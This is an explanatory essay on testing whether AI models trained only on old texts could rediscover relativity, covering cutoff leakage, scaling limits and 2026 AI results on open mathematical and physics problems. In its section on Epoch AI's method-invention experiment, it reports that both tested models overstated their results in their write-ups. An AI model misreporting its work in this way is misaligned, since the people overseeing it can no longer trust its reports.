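The simplest way for later text to get into the training data is through a wrong date. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books that Harvard's library has scanned, and the filter relied on the main date in the catalogue. For a journal or other series, that can be the year the series began. Luo and colleagues traced two of the model's answers, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to later volumes of series that had started before 1913.

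The same fault would ruin a physics test, because physicists publish in long-running journals. *Nature* began in 1869 and devoted an issue to relativity in February 1921. If an archive dated that issue to 1869, the model's training text could include the answer.

An old book can also contain later additions. An editor may have written a new introduction or footnotes for a reprint, and libraries add stamps, catalogue numbers and notes about donors. TimeCapsuleLLM, a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes produces the phrase "Digitized by Google", which shows how easily modern additions end up in the training data. That phrase is harmless, but a footnote about Einstein's later revision of Newton's theory of gravity, in a reprint of Newton's work, would not be.

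Scanning can also introduce modern facts. Almost nothing from before 1931 exists in digital form, so a program has to turn photographs of pages into text. Newer programs built on AI models make fewer mistakes than older programs, but Levine and colleagues found that the newer ones sometimes insert modern facts. When a word is illegible, such a program fills in something that is likely based on modern text.

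Training on even a perfectly clean archive produces a model that only continues text. To make it answer questions, developers train it on examples of questions and good answers, which usually come from people alive today or from a current AI model. Levine and colleagues tried to avoid this by taking their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter-writing. But they then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier, smaller version of talkie answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website.

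The rule for TypewriterLM's training examples was stricter. Every word of an answer had to occur in a passage from before 1913, apart from small grammatical words and minor changes of form. Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. The researchers then trained their own model to write questions for old passages, which gave them nearly 288,000 examples. On 376 prompts, one version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, whose training examples used answers written freely by modern models. So the stricter method reduces performance only slightly, at least for models of this size.

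Rewards can also give a model modern knowledge, even if it never sees a modern sentence. Suppose a model gives an answer resembling light quanta once in 1,000 attempts, and a grader who knows modern physics rewards it. If each round of training doubles the odds of that answer, the model will give it about half the time after ten rounds. The model would have come up with the idea itself, but the grader would have judged that it was the right one. Hassabis's test is partly about that judgement, so any training with rewards should use other problems, with answers that people already knew at the cutoff date.

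### Checking whether a cutoff has held

Luo and colleagues asked several history-limited models to explain 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025 and say when each happened. A Gemini model graded the answers. The figures below use the more lenient of two standards, which requires an answer to include correct information that wasn't in the question but doesn't require the right year. All three models in the figures are versions trained to answer questions, and the TypewriterLM version is the one trained on the larger set of examples.

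| Model | Events before the cutoff explained | Events after the cutoff explained | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 20.3% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| talkie | 53.3% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

The low rates after the cutoff are weak evidence against leaks, because the models also fail on many events that their archives properly cover. GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM cannot explain about four-fifths or more of those events, and talkie cannot explain almost half, so the models would probably miss many leaked events too. Dividing the rate after the cutoff by the rate before it gives a rough correction. If a leaked event were as easy to recall as an ordinary one, about 3% of the later events in the test would have leaked into TypewriterLM's archive. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents, or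 lower, because some of the answers may be lucky guesses.

An average over many events is a poor guide for the Einstein test because a model could contain almost no information about events after 1911 and still have been trained on one article about curved spacetime. Testers would have to search the archive for material on relativity and then question the model about it.

The surprise measure is weaker evidence than it appears. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840 and tests it on chronicles that later historians compiled year by year. Surprise rose with the year, but it also rose for models without the 1840 cutoff, including one trained on the test text itself. Some of the rise must therefore come from the chronicles rather than the cutoff.

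The same experiment shows that a cutoff is gradual. Surprise began to increase well before 1840, because the court chronicles that supply much of the archive end in 1820, and officials didn't compile the next reign's until 1856. People usually write most about an event some time after it happens. A 1911 archive would therefore have plenty of text on Newton's gravity and very little on Einstein's 1907 article, even if every document were dated correctly. A model learns less from a passage it sees once than from an idea it sees in hundreds of books, so it could easily fail to learn the equivalence principle from an archive that contains it.

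### How little old text there is

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. That is roughly 140 times as much text as talkie was trained on, 670 times as much as TypewriterLM's archive and 1,600 times as much as GPT-1900's. The makers of today's leading models generally do not publish how much text they use, but it is unlikely to be less.

The amount of available text limits how large a model is worth training. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that a developer with a fixed amount of computing power does best with about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Talkie was trained at exactly that ratio. Luo and colleagues came close to it by training on their archive about two and a half times, but each further pass helps less.

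Multiplying a model's number of parameters by its number of training tokens, and then by six, gives an estimate of the operations needed to train it. The estimate is 4 × 10²⁰ operations for GPT-1900 and 2 × 10²² for talkie. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is almost 1,900 times talkie's total and nearly 90,000 times GPT-1900's.

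Scanned old text is also lower in quality. In a trial by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary scans reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same computing power. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Their example of a bad scan, a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, is barely readable. Pages of tensor equations, which the Einstein test depends on, would probably come out even worse because of their small superscripts and subscripts.

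Little of the training text is about physics. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of Luo and colleagues' archive, though the Harvard books also include science.

Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. By the 20-to-1 rule, a trillion tokens would suit a model with 50 billion parameters. A 1911 cutoff would remove two decades of that text.

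### What a small model's failure shows

It is reasonable to check how well a model handles existing physics before asking whether it can create new physics. Luo and colleagues tested base versions of several models, which had not yet been trained to answer questions, on the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Most questions have four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%.

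| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Tokens processed in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 140 billion | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing. Hla's extra training on physics may have helped the version that attempted the discoveries, and some of the questions will have involved later science or unfamiliar wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test, on everyday situations, in the style of the 1800s, GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36%, while the modern models' scores fell. But a gain of that size would not make it competent at physics. GPT-1900 failed to find quantum mechanics, but one would expect that of any model this weak, whether or not language models can make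 discoveries in principle.

The physics version of GPT-1900 can also take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 1,500 words, which is shorter than many of the papers it would need to reason about. Yakura and colleagues used talkie in a psychological experiment with 240 people. They kept the conversations structured partly because talkie is less able than a current model to stay coherent in a long exchange.

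Comparison with a modern model of the same size would make such failures easier to interpret. Levine and colleagues have already built a modern twin for talkie, with the same design and computing power but trained on modern web pages. The twin scored higher on tests of knowledge, but about half of the gap on their tests disappeared when they removed questions that made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. If a twin that had read about light quanta could not explain the photoelectric effect either, the older model's failure would reflect its size. If the twin explained it well and the older model never came close, the difference would likely be recall, and it would at least be fair to test a larger pair for discovery.

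The researchers in Ball's feature took the results as a sign that AI is still a long way from a breakthrough like Einstein's. 张 reports that Mullainathan thinks a scientific AI has to combine an understanding of existing human knowledge, real-world data and the ways of manipulating mathematical objects. Models trained on old books have only the first of these, in damaged form. That is a fair judgement of existing systems, but the experiments cannot distinguish a permanent limit of language models from a shortage of text and computing power.

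Nobody has published an attempt near frontier scale. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model that summer at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In September, Yakura and colleagues still listed the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest history-limited models.

Leakage would also be a bigger problem with a larger model. In Luo and colleagues' test, Talkie explained more of the later events than any other model, and it was also the best at explaining earlier ones. A model that is better at learning from a single passage can learn more from one misdated article that the filter missed. Luo and colleagues expect leakage to become harder to control as these models grow, and they name the Einstein test as a use that requires an archive with no leakage.

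A later cutoff would ease the shortage of text. Financial researchers already train families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, so that a model asked to predict share prices has not been trained on text that reveals them. These models are trained on about 100 billion tokens for each year but have at most 4 billion parameters. A test on a discovery from that period, as Wolf proposed, could use far more text, all of it digital from the start, but the testers would have to replace general relativity with a comparable recent discovery.

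## What AI's discoveries on unsolved problems show

No system can look up the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. In 2026, AI systems with access to all of modern mathematics solved several famous open problems. These results are an informal version of the prospective test in the CACM protocol, because no committee chose the problems in advance and nobody has a full count of the failed attempts. Without that count, the successes are evidence of what AI can do at its best, but not of how often it succeeds.

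### Four problems posed by people

The earliest of the four results, from May, refuted the Erdős conjecture. Mullainathan considered the refutation a real conceptual advance, even though the proof combined known ideas.

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations date from the nineteenth century and describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes under its own motion, its pressure p, its viscosity ν and an outside force f:

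∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

The question is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. The Clay Mathematics Institute made it a Millennium Prize problem in 2000. The official statement, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, lists a flow that breaks down under a smooth outside force as one acceptable answer. About 10,000 AI agents proved in 88 hours that this can happen, with the flow's speed becoming infinite, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A computer checked the proof.

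Part of the solution to an unsolved problem can still leak to an AI, because somebody may have an unpublished idea for solving it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents still completed a very hard proof, but people supplied the central idea. In November he and Alpöge released a stronger result, a heavily AI-assisted proof that the flow can break down with no outside force.

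The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT, which has *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions. Each condition holds if at least one of three variables has the value it requires. Trying every combination of values takes about 2ⁿ steps. Around 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that better methods could reduce the 2 only to some limit above 1. The best methods before 2026 took about 1.31ⁿ steps. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the conjecture by showing that for any number *c* above 1, even 1.0001, there is a method that takes fewer than *c*ⁿ steps once *n* is large enough.

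Anthropic published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. Of the four results, this is the most like Einstein's rejection of absolute time, because computer scientists had built a large body of theory on the hypothesis. But they had always called it a hypothesis and knew exactly what would refute it. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) also reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so the method probably did not need concepts very different from those they already had.

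Bernhard Riemann posed the fourth problem in 1859. The Riemann hypothesis says where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero, and this determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. If it is true, the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, by less than

√x · ln x / (8π)

for every *x* from 2,657 upward. For *x* equal to a trillion, the limit is about 1.1 million. The actual difference is 38,263, out of nearly 38 billion primes.

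VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes how Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude over about six weeks and released the proof on 20 November. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The proof was about 17 million lines long, and the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day.

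It is not yet clear whether the proof needed a new concept. Alpöge did not release a conventional paper with it, and readable explanations are only beginning to appear. Luke Sernau and collaborators have since rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, so most of the first version was not essential. The shorter version may contain a powerful new idea, or it may be a very long combination of known ones.

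### Solving a problem and posing one

Hassabis thinks posing a problem is harder than solving one. AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, his own example of a conjecture worth posing, and solved a second Millennium problem, but people posed both of these problems, as well as the other two.

Hassabis was already asking for systems that invent their own hypotheses in January 2025, more than a year before the first of these four results, so he did not change his standard for AGI in response to them. Someone who had expected that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require AGI would have to change their mind, but Hassabis's published statements do not commit him to that view.

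VentureBeat also says people still lead, since they "set the agenda, supply the initial strategies" and interpret the machines' results. People set the agenda in all four cases, but they did not supply the initial strategy for Anthropic's work on 3-SAT if the model found the core algorithm with no human input.

Solving problems and posing them overlap, because solving some problems requires a new concept. For centuries mathematicians had asked which equations they could solve with a formula made of roots and ordinary arithmetic. Évariste Galois answered the question around 1830 by developing the idea of a group, which became more important than the question itself. General relativity also solved a problem that others had already posed.

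A better way to separate these cases is by whether the question settles the form of the answer. Mathematicians could write out the Riemann hypothesis in full long before anyone could prove it, and Lean's library already contained a vetted version for the checkers to compare with Alpöge's. The other three problems were just as definite. In 1911 nobody could have written down the statement "gravity is a metric that obeys these equations" and asked for a proof, because finding that statement was the discovery. Hassabis's distinction holds in this form, and the four results are only weak evidence about whether an AI could take the step Einstein took in 1912.

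These discoveries are still some evidence, because a system working on a long proof has to decide which intermediate statements are worth proving, and this requires a little of the taste that Hassabis considers so hard for machines. However, it becomes clear within hours or days whether an intermediate statement helps to reach the goal. Mathematicians needed decades to see how much depended on Riemann's conjecture, so nobody can yet know whether an AI posed an equally important question in 2026.

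Even translating a known question into Lean takes judgement. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof, written by Claude, of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant about the difficulty of algebraic computations. Lean can confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement, but whether that statement means what Valiant meant "was judged only by AI readers", according to the paper, as quoted by VentureBeat.

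### Physics problems with and without a definite answer

AI has become almost as strong at physics calculations as at proofs. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, asked colleagues for small, unpublished research results that would each take a leading expert about a day to work out. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the best models solved about 60% of them in September 2026, and that GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90%. Steed (2026), in *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？*, gives GPT-6 Astra's final score as 49 out of 50, at an average cost of less than three dollars a problem. The model also found hidden errors in several human solutions, which may explain why the final score was higher.

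Raju does not plan a second edition. He told Steed that AI has almost reached the ceiling for well-defined calculations that people can do, and that the next step up is open research questions, which nobody can use as a graded exam.

There are fewer results on those questions. Steed writes that AI has not yet made a major discovery that physicists recognize as one, and puts physics 6 to 12 months behind mathematics. A 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind the nuclear forces, has passed review, but physicists regard it as confirming what they had already assumed. In another project, the physicist Nathaniel Craig and GPT-6 Astra worked on defining the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, on a grid of points rather than in continuous space. Craig supplied a strategy and the model led the detailed proof work. VentureBeat reports that he calls the result "far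 more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

### A quantum theory of gravity, written with GPT-6 Astra

The AI-assisted work closest in subject to the Einstein test is an attempt to go beyond general relativity. Einstein's theory gives the metric a definite value at every point, whereas in quantum theory physical quantities fluctuate. Physicists can treat gravity as small quantum ripples, called gravitons, on a fixed spacetime, but when they make these calculations more exact, they get infinities that no finite number of adjustments can remove.

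Venkatesa Chandrasekaran (2026), who works at Stanford University and on OpenAI's reasoning team, posted *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* on 25 November. The paper proposes a theory that does not start from a fixed spacetime. The theory's basic unit is a causal diamond, all the places and times a signal could pass through on its way from one event to a later one. Two light cones form the diamond's boundary.

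Einstein's equations restrict the values the metric can take on those cones. Chandrasekaran solves the restrictions first, in the classical theory, and is left with pairs of quantities, *q* and *p*, that can vary freely. He then turns each pair into quantum operators by the standard rule

qp − pq = iħ

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. To describe a larger region, he joins diamonds by matching the quantities on their shared boundary and summing over all the states that could occur there.

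Chandrasekaran states that these sums are finite, including one that would be infinite if he expanded it in powers of Newton's constant, as physicists usually do. He also recovers Einstein's equations at low energies and the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole, with a known correction. Another main result is that a diamond of limited size has only finitely many independent quantum states.

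He limits the size with a "gravitational clock", a measure of how far light travels from near the diamond's lower tip to its widest part. For a round diamond the reading is

u = r ∫ e^Ξ(v) dv, for v from ε to 1

Here *r* is the radius at the widest part, *v* is the fraction of that radius the light has reached, and ε is a small starting fraction. Ξ measures how much gravitational waves have focused the light. In the classical theory Ξ is never negative, so e^Ξ is at least 1 and the reading is at least r(1 − ε). A diamond whose reading is at most ℓ therefore has an area of at most 4πℓ²/(1 − ε)².

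Four days after the paper appeared, Mogni (2026) showed in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* that quantum fluctuations threaten this argument. The uncertainty principle prevents all the fluctuations in the waves from being small at once, and the smallest possible value of Ξ grows as the calculation includes shorter distances. For weak waves on a round background, it eventually exceeds any limit, so no states are left to count. Mogni does not know whether the full theory has the same problem.

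Silva (2026), in *Renormalizing the gravitational clock of a causal diamond in linearized gravity*, found the same problem using a different method. In Silva's calculation, the focusing grows with the fourth power of the highest frequency included. Silva repaired the clock for weak waves by subtracting the contribution of empty space and averaging over a short time, which gives a slightly larger limit on the area. The repair does not work for the full exponential formula, which still gives an infinite reading for empty space.

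Mogni found a second gap, in the proof that the number of states is finite. Part of the argument assumes that a certain sum is finite. Every state adds at least some minimum amount to that sum, so it can be finite only if there are finitely many states, which is what the proof is supposed to show. Mogni suggests an independent calculation that might close the gap.

### Oppenheim's criticism and the paper's answers

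Jonathan Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, had made a similar complaint about circularity the day after the paper appeared. He is a physicist at University College London who works on a rival approach that leaves gravity classical. He calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist and thinks the classical part of the paper looks sound, but says the paper "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity".

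Part of Oppenheim's criticism concerns the method. The products qp and pq are equal in classical physics but not in quantum theory, so one classical formula can lead to several quantum theories. Solving the restrictions before introducing quantum operators involves further choices, and he expects the result to depend on them. He also objects that Chandrasekaran assumes diffeomorphism invariance, the independence from coordinates that general relativity requires, without showing that any theory satisfies the paper's assumptions, and he says the derivation of Einstein's equations relies on an energy operator that the paper never constructs.

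Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check the paper against each. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. He did not check every detail of their work, so the count is weaker evidence than his own objections or Mogni's calculations.

Chandrasekaran answers some of this in the paper's current text. He argues in an appendix that his version of gravity does satisfy the axioms. He finds that the two orders of working, restrictions first or quantum operators first, agree in one simple case. He leaves open the general case and whether different operator orderings predict the same probabilities. He acknowledges that a rigorous proof about the clock "remains to be done", and he leaves the scattering of two gravitons, which he calls an important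 test, to future work. The paper is best described as a proposal with several central steps unproved.

It would be uncertain evidence of machine originality even if those steps were complete. Chandrasekaran says he and GPT-6 Astra developed several of the calculations and proofs together, using about 400 million tokens, but he does not say which ideas came from the model. The approach also closely resembles other work. Ciambelli and Klinger had already quantized gravity on intersecting light-like surfaces and joined them at their shared corner in *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces* (July 2026).

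Oppenheim notes that physics has no proof checker like Lean. Lean's maintainers could certify 17 million lines about prime numbers in a day, while experts disagreed about what a much shorter physics paper had established. Even a flawless derivation would not show that a theory is correct, because a consistent theory can describe a universe other than ours. Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, compares this with general relativity, which explained the known anomaly in Mercury's orbit and then predicted how far starlight would bend.

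Quantum gravity offers few opportunities of that kind. By the accepted formula, a black hole with the mass of the Sun has an entropy of about 10⁷⁷. The correction that Chandrasekaran recovers depends on the logarithm of the area, and the natural logarithm of 10⁷⁷ is only about 177. No foreseeable measurement could detect a difference that small. Physicists therefore have to judge such a theory mainly by whether it agrees with other theories, and if an AI found the right one, it might be a long time before anyone knew.

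### An experiment in inventing a method

Invention is easier to test in machine learning, because a researcher can try out a new idea in hours. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on 7 October, the research group Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. This resembles Wolf's suggestion to test a model on a discovery made after its knowledge cutoff.

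GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, the models would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2, respectively. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

The models could measure how well each of their ideas worked, so the lack of a proof checker cannot explain their failure. A lack of originality may not fully explain it either. Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already knew of the human method, and they did better but still did not fully solve the task. Part of the difficulty must therefore have been in making a known idea work.

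The experiment covered only one method, and its budget was small compared with that of the Navier–Stokes work. If OpenAI's 10,000 agents all worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, about a century of continuous work. Nobody knows whether the same effort would have produced the training method. The result is good evidence that leading models of mid-2026 could not reliably invent on demand, but weaker evidence about what a large team of them could do.

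### Hassabis's forecasts after February

Hassabis shortened his AGI forecasts during the year. In February he said five to eight years, and then within five. In May, after Google's developer conference, he told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now considered 2029 possible. In October, Kanchwala reported a forecast of two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029, and quoted him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

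In May his main reason was growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. AI agents had begun to work, and he could imagine how useful they would be a year later. He also described "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make the engineers who build AI much more productive. He told Axios that some of his language, such as saying that humanity is in the "foothills of the singularity", was deliberately provocative because he wanted governments and economists to prepare more urgently.

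Most of the year's mathematical results came too late to influence Hassabis's May forecast, and even his October forecast came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The reasons he gave in May concern the speed of AI development, not any sign that systems had begun to pose good questions. Systems could still gain that ability sooner if agents speed up development by taking over more of the research. But a central part of that research is inventing better training methods, and the two models in Epoch AI's experiment managed little of that.
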